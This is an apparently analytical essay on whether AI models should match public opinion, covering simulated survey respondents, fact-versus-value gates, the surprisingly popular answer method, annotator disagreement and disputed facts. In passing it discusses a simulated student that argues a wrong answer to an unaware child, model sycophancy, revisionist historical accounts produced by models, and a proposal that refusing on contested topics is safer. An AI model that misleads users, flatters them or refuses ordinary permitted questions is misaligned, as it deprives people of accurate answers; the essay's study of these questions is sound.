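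What a simulation has to get right depends on how people will use it. A single simulated answer only has to be something such a person might plausibly say. Presenting a thousand answers as a survey sample implies that the proportions are about right too, which is much harder to justify. A student simulator also has to respond to teaching as the student would. If it holds the right misconception but drops it after any feedback at all, it may simulate the student's first answer well but the response to feedback badly.

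One could defend distributional pluralism on the same grounds, by treating every reply as a simulation of a randomly chosen member of the public, but only if users knew they were getting a simulation. Those users would have little reason to ask such an assistant a factual question unless they wanted to find out what people believe, and they could learn that more directly from a second-order report.

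### When the reader doesn't see the prompt

The prompt usually contains the information that makes a simulation honest, but the people who read the answer may never see the prompt. Suppose a company builds a simulated student for trainee teachers and hides the instructions from users. A child who opens the program for homework help, unaware that it is a simulation, could read that 82 − 25 is 63 and rely on that answer. A simulator trained to keep its misconception might even argue for the answer if the child objected.

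The label can also disappear later. A consultancy might simulate a survey, describe its method in an appendix, and then see a newspaper report that 58 percent of savers don't understand interest. Even if the percentage were right, readers would wrongly believe that someone had asked real savers. Simulated answers may also end up in another model's training data. If the label is lost, that model could learn to give them as plain answers, as happened in the experiments by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues.

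Even within one conversation, it can be hard to tell when the simulation ends. A user talking to a simulated saver might ask, "Is that really how interest works?" If the user wants to know, the honest answer is €2,420, and staying in character would mislead them. But a trainee financial adviser could ask the same question to test whether the simulated saver is sure, and then the correction would spoil the exercise. The wording alone doesn't show which of them is asking. A program could avoid the problem by giving users a clear way to leave the simulation, such as a button.

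The opposite mistake is to correct a belief that the user only wanted the model to take into account. If someone says her father thinks the Earth is flat and asks what he would say about photographs from space, she needs an answer that starts from his belief. He might say the photographs are fake. A reply that only explains why the Earth is round would be true but wouldn't answer her question. The model can describe the father's view accurately without endorsing it, as long as the reply makes clear whose view it is.

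Putting that information in the reply is safer than leaving it in the prompt, because someone may copy the reply into another document. "The photographs are fake" would then become a false claim, while "He would probably say the photographs are fake" would still make sense. For a simulated survey, researchers can store the description of the person and the correct answer next to each simulated answer, so that anyone who opens the data can see which answers are mistakes. A simulated student or customer would sound unnatural if every sentence began with a disclaimer, so the program has to show the label on the screen instead. A user who copies the text can still leave that label behind.

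## Proposals to match opinion only on questions of value

An assistant that isn't simulating anyone could match public opinion only on questions of value, such as whether a city should have more car-free streets, and answer questions of fact from the evidence. Several researchers propose some version of this restriction, but they differ on which questions the assistant should answer by matching opinion.

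### Who proposes the restriction

Sorensen and colleagues defined distributional pluralism for every kind of question, but near the end of their paper they write that there may be less need for pluralism where there is "a single correct objective to optimize". Their examples are the efficiency of a system and performance in a two-player game. They don't mention factual questions there, though a question with one right answer seems to fit that description.

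Later papers are more explicit. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, adapt a model's advice to each user's values. They write that training a model towards one common standard works well for objective tasks such as factual question answering, but can fail for career advice or social dilemmas. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) assigns pluralism to "normative disagreement", meaning disagreement about what is good or right. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) reserves it for disagreements that facts can't resolve, partly because people disagree about which facts matter.

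Poole and Jahanbakhsh mention objective tasks together with subjects of substantial consensus, but consensus doesn't make an answer true.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, would also exclude some questions of value from opinion matching. They train a small set of reward models, which are programs that score an assistant's replies. If 60 percent of annotators prefer reply A to reply B, reward models with 60 percent of the total weight should score A higher. Each reward model shapes its own version of the assistant, and an operator can draw one version at random for each request. They consider this especially valuable for creative work, such as writing stories or generating images.

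On highly contested or sensitive issues, however, they don't want the assistant to mirror the population. They think it is often safer for the assistant to answer neutrally, or to refuse where necessary. They also acknowledge that an assistant that refuses too often is less useful, and that an apparently neutral answer can hide a bias in how it frames the question.

Adopting both restrictions would limit matching mostly to matters of taste, creative work and milder questions of policy. It would exclude factual questions because they have right answers, and questions about abortion or immigration because they are too contested. But the fairness argument for matching is strongest on divisive political questions, where an assistant with a single slant could do the most to spread one group's views.

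*Demographic Pluralism* takes nearly the opposite position. It argues that the useful target is often the population's spread of opinion, even on a subject like vaccination, where the medical evidence is clear, and its tests include health questions.

Its example is public health messaging, though, and a health department planning a campaign needs to know how many people distrust a vaccine and why. The department can learn this from an estimate of public opinion, without an assistant that tells parents the vaccine is dangerous as often as members of the public believe it is. A restriction by subject would therefore be too broad if it also stopped models from estimating opinion about facts. The restriction should apply to assistants presenting the public's answers as their own.

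### When popular answers count as correct

Any proposal to match opinion only on questions of value needs a rule for telling which questions have a correct answer. Sorensen and colleagues' definitions are a starting point. They call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if "the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree" with it. A reasonable answer needs only suggestive evidence or the agreement of a significant part of the population. They add that further top-down restrictions, such as safety, may apply.

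Each definition contains an "or", so an answer can qualify on popularity alone. Suppose 95 percent of people, across all backgrounds, accept a false claim. The claim counts as correct because nearly everyone agrees with it, and its denial also counts as correct because someone can verify it. If 70 percent accept the claim, it probably no longer counts as correct, but it still counts as reasonable, so limiting the matching to reasonable answers wouldn't exclude it.

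One could apply the definitions in a fixed order, looking for a verified answer first and considering the reasonable ones only if there is none. Sorensen and colleagues probably intend something like this, since they introduce reasonable answers for questions with no single established correct answer. This would deal with the 70 percent claim only if someone had checked it. One method they suggest for finding the reasonable answers is to survey people, group similar answers and drop those with too little support, but this doesn't check the answers against the evidence.

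No minimum level of support separates true answers from false ones. A threshold of 20 percent would exclude "The Earth is flat", at 10 percent, but keep the claim about hidden evidence of alien visitors, at 38 percent. It would also exclude a true answer that only 15 percent of people knew.

Halpern and colleagues' method for removing extreme reward models has a similar weakness. They measure how often a reward model disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator, and show that removing the most extreme ones can be done with little loss in the overall match. If 70 percent of annotators prefer a false answer, a reward model that prefers the true answer disagrees with 70 percent of them, while one that prefers the false answer disagrees with only 30 percent. Over many such questions, the more accurate reward model would look more extreme.

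The top-down restrictions would therefore have to exclude most popular falsehoods. Safety is a good reason to exclude a false claim about the dose of a drug, but not the harmless false claim that Philadelphia, rather than Harrisburg, is the capital of Pennsylvania. To exclude popular falsehoods in general, the restrictions would have to classify an answer as unreasonable whenever the evidence clearly refutes it, no matter how many people agree with it. Requiring both evidence and popularity would be too strict. No evidence can establish that quiet streets matter more than parking, so questions of value would have no reasonable answers.

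Someone then has to judge the evidence on every factual question. Sorensen and colleagues note that using expert annotators to decide what is reasonable may be hard to scale. A capable model could do much of the judging, but a model that can identify false popular answers can usually identify the true answer too. It could then give that answer without using the survey.

### A gate that sorts questions

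In practice, the restriction requires a gate, a step that sorts each question before the model answers it. If the gate classifies a question as factual, the model gives the answer that the evidence best supports. If the gate classifies it as value-laden, the model draws its answer according to the public's shares. (Some companies' rules for their assistants also treat factual and contested questions differently, though without the random draw.)

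Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system adjusts a reply to the user's values only when it rates the query as relevant to at least one value. A language model scores each query 0, 0.5 or 1 for its relevance to each of 19 basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. If all the scores are 0, as they should be for a purely factual request, the system does not change the reply. Otherwise, it multiplies each score by how much the user cares about that value and steers the reply towards the two values with the highest results.

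This gate detects whether values are relevant to a question, but a question can involve values and still have a factual answer. "Is this vaccine safe for my daughter?" would probably score above 0 for security, even though the vaccine's safety is a matter of evidence. Treating it as a question of value might do little harm in a system that only changes the emphasis of its advice, but a system that matches opinion could tell some parents that a safe vaccine is dangerous.

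*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how accurately a simple sorter can separate factual conversations from subjective ones. The researchers used a language model to judge whether replies in 700,000 conversations between users and Anthropic's Claude models relied mainly on facts or required significant interpretation. They kept 308,210 conversations (44 percent) as subjective. Human reviewers checked a sample and found the sorting 94 percent accurate. The researchers were filtering finished conversations, whereas a gate has to decide before there is a reply to read.

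An error rate of about 5 percent is therefore a plausible starting point for an example. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions, of which 700 are factual and 300 are about values, and the gate misplaces 5 percent of each. It sends 35 factual questions to be answered by matching. If the public is right 60 percent of the time, the expected number of false answers is

$$700 \times 0.05 \times (1 - 0.6) = 14$$

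The gate also misclassifies 15 questions of value as factual, so every user who asks one gets the same answer.

Fourteen false answers are far fewer than the 280 that would result from matching on all 700 factual questions. (Both figures ignore the model's own mistakes on questions it answers from the evidence.) But an assistant that answered a million such questions a day would still give 14,000 false answers a day because of the gate. A developer can reduce this number by making the gate slower to classify a question as value-laden, at the cost of more single verdicts:

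| Policy | Factual questions answered by matching | Expected false answers from matching | Value questions given a single verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match on everything | 700 | 280 | 0 |
| Gate misplaces 5% of each | 35 | 14 | 15 |
| Cautious gate: misplaces 1% of factual and 20% of value questions | 7 | about 3 | 60 |
| Match on nothing | 0 | 0 | 300 |

The last column assumes that a model must give a verdict whenever it isn't matching public opinion. The model could instead state what the evidence shows and then set out the main positions, which would be a sensible default when the gate classifies a question with low confidence. This wouldn't help with questions that the gate misclassifies with high confidence.

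### Why the errors cluster

The arithmetic so far treats all questions as equally hard to sort. In reality, a gate is unlikely to mistake a question about the melting point of aluminium for a question of value, but much more likely to make that mistake with a factual question about immigration.

People make the same kind of mistake. *Fact-opinion differentiation*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, analyses a 2019 YouGov survey that asked Americans to sort twelve claims into statements of fact and statements of opinion. A statement of fact is one that evidence can prove or disprove, so it can be false. On average, respondents classified 59.9 percent of the claims correctly, when guessing would give 50 percent. Only 26 percent correctly classified the false claim that the Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old as a statement of fact. The researchers suspect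 that many of the others thought the claim was wrong but believed people were entitled to their opinion.

Some of the errors were partisan. The more strongly respondents favoured one party over the other, the more they tended to classify their own side's claims as facts and the other side's as opinions. Education and political knowledge reduced other errors but did little to reduce these. A gate trained on labels from people like these could therefore learn their partisan errors, and hiring better-educated annotators might not help much.

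Other claims are hard for anyone to classify. The article discusses an earlier Pew survey that included the claim that voter fraud "has undermined the results of our elections". Evidence can show how much fraud there was, but people can disagree about how much would undermine a result. Questions about climate change and evolution often combine evidence and values in a similar way.

A gate with only two outputs also has no category for factual questions on which the research is divided. *When Roles Fail* (2026), which studies how models analyse political statements, uses three categories: claims with measurable outcomes, claims on which the evidence is divided, and positions that depend mainly on values. If a gate treats a claim from the second category as settled, the model will sound too certain, and if it treats the claim as a matter of value, the model will answer according to opinion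 polls and ignore the available evidence.

Models' sorting errors also vary with the subject. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) tested models up to GPT-5.2 on whether a sentence argues for a position, against it or neither. On the death penalty, 43.2 percent of all errors came from reading a neutral sentence as an argument against. On marijuana, 33 percent came from reading one as an argument in favour. The results show that models can mistake a plain description for a political stance, though not that they make more errors on contested subjects, because the percentages are shares of errors. A gate that made this mistake with questions could treat a request for execution statistics as a question of value, and the model's answer would then match public opinion.

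A small average error rate can be misleading if the errors cluster. Suppose 100 of the 700 factual questions are on politically contested subjects, and 30 of the gate's 35 errors fall there. If the public is still right 60 percent of the time, matching its opinion gives 12 false answers to the contested questions and 2 to the other 600. The total remains 14, but the rate is 12 percent on contested questions and about 0.3 percent on the rest. The public may also be right less often where a false belief has become part of a political identity. If it were right only 40 percent of the time on the contested questions, matching would give 18 false answers to them instead of 12.

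### Experts as the reference population

A developer could avoid much of this by changing whom the model matches. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) asks whether the model should match global users, local communities, domain experts or historically marginalised groups. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a jury used to evaluate a model could represent a particular kind of expertise. A model matched to geologists would almost never give the Earth's age as 10,000 years, even if a gate wrongly classified the question as one of value.

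A model that matches expert opinion still draws its answer at random. If 80 percent of doctors recommend one treatment for a condition and 20 percent recommend another, one patient in five would hear only the minority's recommendation.

Experts can also be wrong together. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked art professionals to estimate the prices of 90 twentieth-century artworks. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 percent chance of correctly pricing it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10 percent of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and leaned towards a low price when unsure. A vote counts that shared knowledge once for each panelist. A model that matched the professionals' opinions would still be wrong about such a work most of the time.

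Experts have less claim to be the reference population on questions of value. A surgeon knows the risks of an operation better than the patient does, but has no special knowledge of how much risk the patient should accept. So a developer who uses experts for factual questions and the public for questions of value still needs a way to tell the two kinds of question apart, and must also choose which experts to use for each factual question.

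### Sorting claim by claim

Many questions involve both facts and values, so a system cannot classify them as purely one or the other. Whether a city should expand car-free streets depends on what people want from their streets, but a useful answer would also include claims about injuries, shop sales and journey times. A system could draft an answer, split it into separate claims and check the factual ones against the evidence. It would then match public opinion, or describe the range of views, only on the judgement about what matters most.

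Researchers already do this kind of sorting when they analyse conversations. Costello and colleagues divided the claims in conversations about conspiracy theories into six types. When the participant's belief was false or mostly false, a conversation contained 27.6 claims on average. About 40 percent of these were specific empirical claims and about 5 percent were moral or political, so even an argument about politics can consist largely of checkable claims. When the belief was too vague to check, the share of specific empirical claims was 13 percentage points lower.

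The errors are more frequent at this level but smaller. If an answer contains ten claims and the sorter gets each one wrong 5 percent of the time, independently, the chance of at least one error is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

Four answers in ten would contain a misplaced claim, but each error would affect only a sentence or so instead of the whole reply.

Some factual claims are hard to find because they are part of a sentence about something else. In an example from *AFaCTA* (2024), which used language models to detect factual claims in political speeches, a politician describes a future transport system that "meets the needs of our growing population". GPT-3.5 missed the claim that the population is growing. Newer models probably do better, but a sorter can miss a false claim in the same way.

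Even a perfect method for separating factual claims from value judgments wouldn't settle which true claims to include. An answer about car-free streets that discusses only injuries and one that discusses only shop sales could both be accurate and leave readers with opposite impressions. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* treats disagreement about which facts matter as part of what pluralism should address, and checking claims one at a time does not resolve that disagreement.

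### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec and colleagues proposed a way to find the right answer from a crowd's responses even when most people in it are wrong. They ask each person to answer a question and to predict what share of other people will give each answer. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, presumably because it is a large and historic city, and they expect almost everyone to agree. The minority who know the capital is Harrisburg also expect most people to say yes, because they can see why the mistake is tempting. The actual share of "yes" answers is therefore lower than predicted. In an interview quoted by RetailWire, McCoy said that about a third of a group of MIT students correctly answered no, compared with a prediction of 23 percent.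 Because "no" was about ten points more popular than predicted, the method selects it, whereas a model matched to those students would have given the wrong answer about two times in three.

Prelec and colleagues explain why this works by imagining two worlds. In the actual world, Philadelphia isn't the capital and 60 percent of people say yes. In the other world, it is the capital and 90 percent say yes. People know both percentages but not which world they live in. Someone who gives probability $q$ to the world where Philadelphia is the capital should predict a "yes" share of

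$$(1-q) \times 0.6 + q \times 0.9 = 0.6 + 0.3q$$

This is above 60 percent for anyone who isn't certain of the truth. Suppose people start out thinking the two worlds equally likely and treat their own hunch as evidence. By Bayes' rule, a person who leans towards yes ends up with

$$q = \frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.6} = 0.6$$

and predicts 78 percent. A person who leans towards no has $q = 0.1/(0.1+0.4) = 0.2$ and predicts 66 percent. With 60 percent of people in the first group and 40 percent in the second, the average prediction is 73.2 percent. Only 60 percent actually say yes, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer.

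The method can also select the majority's answer. When Prelec and colleagues asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, most people correctly said yes, and the share who did was higher than people had predicted.

Asking people how confident they are cannot replace asking them to predict how others will vote, because the predictions supply information that votes and confidence lack. On the Philadelphia question, those who were wrong were about as confident as those who were right. Prelec and colleagues also prove that two questions with opposite correct answers can produce the same votes and confidence levels, so no formula that uses only votes and confidence could get both right.

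Across 490 questions, the method made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48 percent on questions about state capitals but only 14 percent on general knowledge. In the general-knowledge study, people usually predicted a fairly even split, which left the method few chances to overrule the majority. In MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*, the economist Aurelien Baillon likewise says that if people have no idea what others think and guess 50–50, the surprisingly popular answer is just the majority's. On art prices, the method helped correct for experts' shared caution by requiring only about 25 percent of votes to classify a work as expensive, compared with the 50 percent a majority vote needs.

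These results depend on people predicting each other's answers roughly as the two-worlds model assumes, which seems doubtful for fringe beliefs. Suppose 10 percent of people agree that the Earth is flat, but the average person predicts only 5 percent. "Flat" would then be more popular than expected, and the method would choose it. This can't happen in the model, which assumes that people know how common the belief would be in either world. But people may well underestimate how many others hold a belief that they have never heard anyone defend. Prelec and colleagues accept that the method can't do better than the evidence people have, and that respondents could manipulate it by predicting low support for the answer they want to win.

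The method could fail for a different reason if language models made the predictions. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) trains models with the Bayesian truth serum, a related scoring rule by Prelec that rewards answers that are more common than predicted. It notes that the advantage of honest answers shrinks towards zero when the frequency of each answer in the population is public knowledge. A model that had read the published survey would predict its result, so no answer would be surprisingly popular.

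Existing opinion surveys generally don't ask for the predictions, so a developer would need new surveys. The task also gets harder when there are more than two possible answers. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) points out that extending the method directly to rankings of $m$ alternatives would require predictions about $m!$ possible rankings (120 for five alternatives), so it develops a version that needs only partial votes and predictions.

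The method may still be worth using when nobody can look up the answer. Prelec and colleagues suggest using it for disputes in history or law, and for judging what would have happened under a different policy. But on a question of value, an answer can be more popular than expected without being more correct. If people underestimate how many of their neighbours want car-free streets, the method will choose car-free streets, even though the result shows only that people misjudge their neighbours. A developer would still need a way to decide which questions to use it on.

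## Factual questions with more than one defensible answer

A gate that has a model answer factual questions from the evidence assumes that the evidence supports one answer. This is true of the capital of Pennsylvania, which is Harrisburg, so anyone who says Philadelphia is wrong. But people sometimes give different answers to a factual question without any of them being mistaken. It would be wrong to treat that disagreement as error, and there might be some factual questions on which a model should match the range of answers people give.

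### How readers disagree about what a sentence implies

The clearest examples come from annotation, the work of labelling data to train and test models. In natural language inference, annotators read two sentences and decide whether the second is definitely correct given the first (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). In one pair, the first sentence describes a person "gliding with a huge parachute attached to them", and the second is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute." *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) reports 100 labels for this pair, 50 for entailment and 50 for neutral.

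Both answers make sense. Parachutes normally bring people down safely, so a reader who fills in ordinary knowledge will accept the second sentence. A stricter reader will object that someone gliding for fun isn't falling to safety. The two readers understand the words the same way but differ on how much a reader may assume. Researchers call differences like this, which don't come from mistakes, human label variation.

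Nie and colleagues' dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. About two thirds of the items are sentence pairs from two older datasets, SNLI and MNLI. The researchers chose pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. With 100 labels, the majority answer changed for 25 percent of the SNLI pairs and 32 percent of the MNLI pairs. Because the researchers had picked pairs with low agreement, the pairs whose answer changed make up only about 4 percent of the full SNLI set and 5 percent of the full MNLI set.

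We should expect many of these changes, because five people are a small sample. If 60 percent of all readers would choose one label and 40 percent another, the chance that a group of five favours the less popular one is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.4^k\,0.6^{5-k} \approx 0.32$$

Small samples are a poor explanation for some other changes. In one pair, the first sentence describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the second says she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators said the second sentence follows from the first, but 93 of the later 100 chose neutral. If only 7 percent of readers think it follows, a group of five would include three or more of them about three times in a thousand. Nie and colleagues may have picked an unusual example, but the instructions or the kind of people annotating could also have made a difference.

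Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the splits. Workers had to pass a test of five easy items, and about one in ten of the items they then labelled was a hidden check with a known answer. Nie and colleagues also collected another 100 labels for a sample of items from a separate group. The average Jensen-Shannon distance between the two groups' labels was 0.06 on the SNLI pairs and 0.07 on the MNLI pairs. The closest of the models they tested, all from 2020 or earlier, had distances of 0.22 and 0.31.

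A split in answers that reappears with new people could still be due to a common error, even though it isn't random noise. If we asked another hundred people for the capital of Pennsylvania, most would probably say Philadelphia again, although the capital is Harrisburg.

### Calibration without an agreed label

If readers split evenly between two labels, it's unclear what it would mean for a model to be calibrated. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups a model's predictions by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its predictions that were correct. On annotated data, "correct" normally means matching the majority label.

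Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, show what this does to a model that reproduces people's shares perfectly. On an item that people split 60–40, it gives the majority label a probability of 0.6. Its top answer always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100 percent, and the measure treats it as underconfident by 40 points. Because its accuracy is 1 in every group, its calibration error over a whole dataset is

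$$\text{ECE} = 1 - \text{average majority share}$$

On the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, this calibration error was 0.25, which means the majority label received about 75 percent of the votes on average. RoBERTa, an older language model trained for the task, scored 0.14 and so appeared better calibrated, even though its average total variation distance from people's labels was 0.26. Temperature scaling, the adjustment Jo also tried, cut RoBERTa's calibration error to 0.03. But it reduced the distance from people's labels only to 0.22, and fewer items had a near-perfect match than before.

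Baan and colleagues conclude that when people inherently disagree about an item, a model should match the share of people who chose each label instead of aiming for the majority label. This is calibration to a population, but on a question about meaning rather than opinion.

Wagner and Abend object that this confuses the share of annotators who choose a label with the probability that the label is correct. In the headphones pair, for example, only 7 percent of annotators said that the woman was definitely listening to music. But she probably was, since people wearing headphones usually are. A model that put the probability at 7 percent based on the annotators' answers would be badly wrong.

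The best reply is that the objection holds only if the annotators are trying to predict something that exists apart from their answers, and on the parachute pair there may be no such thing. Nie and colleagues cite the view that research on textual inference should model the inferences people actually make. If the question is how readers interpret the sentence, the 50–50 split is the answer, and neither half of the annotators is wrong. Baan and colleagues limit their claim to tasks where people inherently disagree. Wagner and Abend acknowledge that in a later paper Baan's group distinguished a model's confidence from human label variation and discussed the merits of measuring each.

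The reply succeeds for questions about how people read something, and fails for questions about what happened.

Even where this argument succeeds, it doesn't support answering at random. Baan and colleagues discuss a classifier whose probabilities a researcher can inspect, whereas a chatbot user sees only one answer. In that answer, the chatbot can state that about half of readers would accept the second sentence.

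### Asking annotators for their reasons

Baan and colleagues note that it is hard to tell inherent disagreement from noise. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried to separate the two by asking annotators for their reasons. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs from ChaosNLI and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, 1,933 in total. At least a month later, each of them read all the explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

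In one pair, the first statement is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second is that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the first statement gives no maximum price, and all four annotators accepted both explanations. Another chose entailment, with an explanation that all four later rejected. The fourth chose contradiction because the first statement mentions cents, not $5. That annotator later rejected this explanation, but two of the other three accepted it. Contradiction is therefore an error by the study's definition, but it would have counted as valid if the other three annotators had decided.

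When each label is counted once per pair, 129 of 878 labels were errors. The average number of labels per pair fell from 1.76 to 1.50 after the annotators checked their own explanations, and to 1.28 when their peers decided instead. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 and 0.69, respectively. Some of this rise is expected because removing labels that few people accept leaves a more uniform set. But many pairs kept more than one label, so the original spread included both error and genuine variation.

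Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested ways of finding the errors, scoring each method by how near the top of a ranked list it placed them. A random order scored 14.7. Ranking labels by how few of ChaosNLI's 100 workers had chosen them scored 32.5, and ranking them by how few of the four trained annotators had chosen them scored 40.8. Ranking them by how few approvals they got from the other annotators scored 46.5. This suggests that judging reasons works better than counting votes, though much of the improvement over the ChaosNLI ranking may come from the choice of annotators.

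The method works best for slips that people recognise on a second look. Someone who believes that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania would probably still accept that answer a month later, along with the explanation that it is the state's largest city. Most of their peers would accept it too, so the method would treat a common misconception as valid variation.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, looked for statistical signs of the difference in the same data. They modelled the chance that judge $k$ accepts annotator $i$'s label on item $j$ as

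$$\mathrm{logit}\,P(V_{kij}=1) = \alpha + u_i + u_k + u_j + u_{ik}$$

The four $u$ terms stand for the annotator, the judge, the item and the pairing of annotator and judge. If the item term varies most, people probably share one standard and find some items hard. If the annotator and pairing terms vary most, people probably have stable interpretations of their own.

The variances were 1.16 for judges, 0.94 for items, 0.23 for pairings and 0.02 for annotators. Chew and colleagues conclude that the data fit individual interpretations better than a single truth. That seems too strong, because the annotator and pairing terms are much smaller than the item term, the opposite of what their test requires. The large variance for judges may only mean that some people are stricter than others. The study also had only four annotators.

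Another of their results is better evidence of genuine variation, because people stood by their answers even when others disagreed. On ambiguous items, the odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times higher, but the odds that annotators later rejected their own label were about a third lower.

However, annotators can stand by an answer and still be wrong. Chew and colleagues give the example of two annotators who judge twice whether vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures. One has medical knowledge and says "true" both times, while the other wrongly says "false" both times. Chew and colleagues accept that such stable disagreements can come from differences in expertise, or from a shortcut that several annotators share, and they describe their test as evidence for human label variation, not proof of it.

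### When recognised authorities conflict

People can also disagree because the sources they would normally check disagree. Fane and Surdeanu, in *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, collected 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata, a public database that can list several values for the same fact. None of the four language models they tested reliably acknowledged the disputes, and reasoning mode, in which a model works through a question before replying, hurt more than it helped. Reasoning may push a model to settle on one answer, though this is a guess. *Beyond Averages* tentatively suggests the same explanation for its finding that reasoning made simulated survey answers less accurate.

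Fane and Surdeanu argue that factual questions can have several legitimate answers, depending on which sources and authorities one recognises. On such questions, a model that confidently gives one answer fails to represent people, much as a model with a single political slant does.

Territorial disputes are a good example. Britain governs the Falkland Islands, but Argentina claims them. Someone who thinks Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania can look it up and find they are wrong, but anyone who looks up who owns the Falklands will find one answer on a British government map and another on an Argentine one. Both sides can agree on who governs the islands today and still disagree about which treaties, events and principles decide who owns them.

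The number of people who support a country's claim to a territory doesn't determine whether the claim is right. Suppose everyone in two rival countries backs their own country's claim, and one country has three times as many people. A model matched to the combined population would assign the territory to the larger country in three out of four replies. A vote among the territory's residents could be relevant, but only if their wishes should decide who owns it, and the two countries may dispute that too.

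Matching public opinion gives some users a false answer when the question involves a misconception, but on a disputed border it gives every user a one-sided answer, and different users get contradictory ones. Describing public opinion instead of adopting it would avoid the contradiction but leave out the most important facts: who governs the territory, who claims it and which claims other states recognise. A reply that states these facts is more useful and can be the same for everyone.

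The language of the question could also affect which side of a dispute a user hears. *Same question, different history* (2026) proposes a test of this using disputes over who deserves historical credit for something, such as printing. It puts 21 disputes to 11 models in 12 languages, with two forms of each question and five repetitions, for a total of 27,720 replies. A reply scores 0 if it presents one claimant, or none, as settled fact, 1 if it also mentions a rival or says that credit is sometimes given differently, and 2 if it presents the credit as genuinely disputed. In a given dispute, some of the languages are not associated with any claimant, which helps separate the effect of asking in a claimant's language from the effect of changing language at all.

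The same design would work for borders. Researchers could ask a model in English, Spanish and Finnish which country the Falklands belong to. If it answered Britain in English and Argentina in Spanish, it might match the opinions of British and Argentine users quite well, but its answers would be incompatible.

Choosing the claimants can be difficult too. In the dispute over printing, the Korean claimant is Choe Yun-ui, but Korean commemorations honour the Jikji (an early printed book) and the city of Cheongju rather than him. *Same question, different history* therefore recommends reporting results both with and without him.

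### Telling the two kinds of spread apart

Conflict between authorities is a useful sign that a disagreement isn't just a popular mistake, but it can mislead. *Preserving Historical Truth* describes a dataset of 500 contested events from 45 countries, each with a factual account and a revisionist one that distorts, omits or reframes established facts. If a government promotes the revisionist account, two apparent authorities conflict even though one is wrong. A model that presented both accounts as equally credible would help spread the false one. The medium-sized models tested sometimes produced revisionist accounts, at rates that varied with the model, the country and the type of prompt.

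Sources can also conflict because a question is unclear. *Blind Men and the Elephant*, which tests models on questions where sources conflict, lists both 26 and 27 August 1910 as answers to a question about Mother Teresa's birth date. Some sources treat the day of her baptism as her true birthday. A question that specified birth or baptism would need only one answer.

The examples suggest three possible tests:

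| Question | Would new people split in a similar way? | Do authorities conflict? | Would shared evidence and a clearer question settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Pennsylvania | Probably | No | Yes |
| Parachute pair | Yes | No authority to consult | Probably not |
| Mother Teresa's birthday | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| A documented massacre that a government denies | Probably | Yes | It should |
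| Sovereignty over the Falklands | Probably | Yes | Probably not |

The first test doesn't help, because misconceptions are as repeatable as genuine disputes. The second groups the denied massacre with the Falklands. The third separates the cases best but is the hardest to apply, because it depends on what people would conclude if they considered the evidence fairly. Their actual conclusions are a poor substitute. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, most people who believed a conspiracy theory still believed it after seeing good evidence against it, but their continued belief didn't make the theory a matter of genuine dispute. In other cases the evidence no longer exists, so a question with one true answer may stay open forever.

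A model therefore has to judge the evidence before deciding whether to present a disagreement as open. If historians have documented a massacre that a government denies, the reply should state that the massacre happened and that the government denies it. If the question is who owns the Falklands, the reply can describe the British and Argentine claims without choosing between them.

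## Climate change and evolution: where fact and value mix

Scientists overwhelmingly agree that humans evolved from earlier species and that human activity is the main cause of recent global warming. The US public is divided on both, largely along religious and political lines. Unlike a dispute over a border, these disputes have an answer that the evidence supports. But people may answer partly to show which group they belong to, so it isn't clear how far a model that matched their answers would be copying their beliefs about the facts.

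### How the wording changes the shares

At least four national surveys in 2026 asked Americans why the Earth is warming. In March, 48 percent said it was mostly because of human activity, such as burning fossil fuels, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026). Another 22 percent chose natural patterns, 12 percent said there was no solid evidence of warming, and 17 percent weren't sure.

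The other surveys offered different choices. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), by the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University, reports on a survey that asked people to assume that warming is happening. In April, 59 percent chose human causes and 27 percent chose natural ones. The National Center for Science Education's summary, also titled *Climate Change in the American Mind*, reports that 7 percent rejected the premise. Gallup asked whether "pollution from human activities" or natural changes were more to blame. In March, 64 percent chose human activities and 34 percent chose natural changes, according to Branch's *Concerns about climate change remain high but politicized, says Gallup*.

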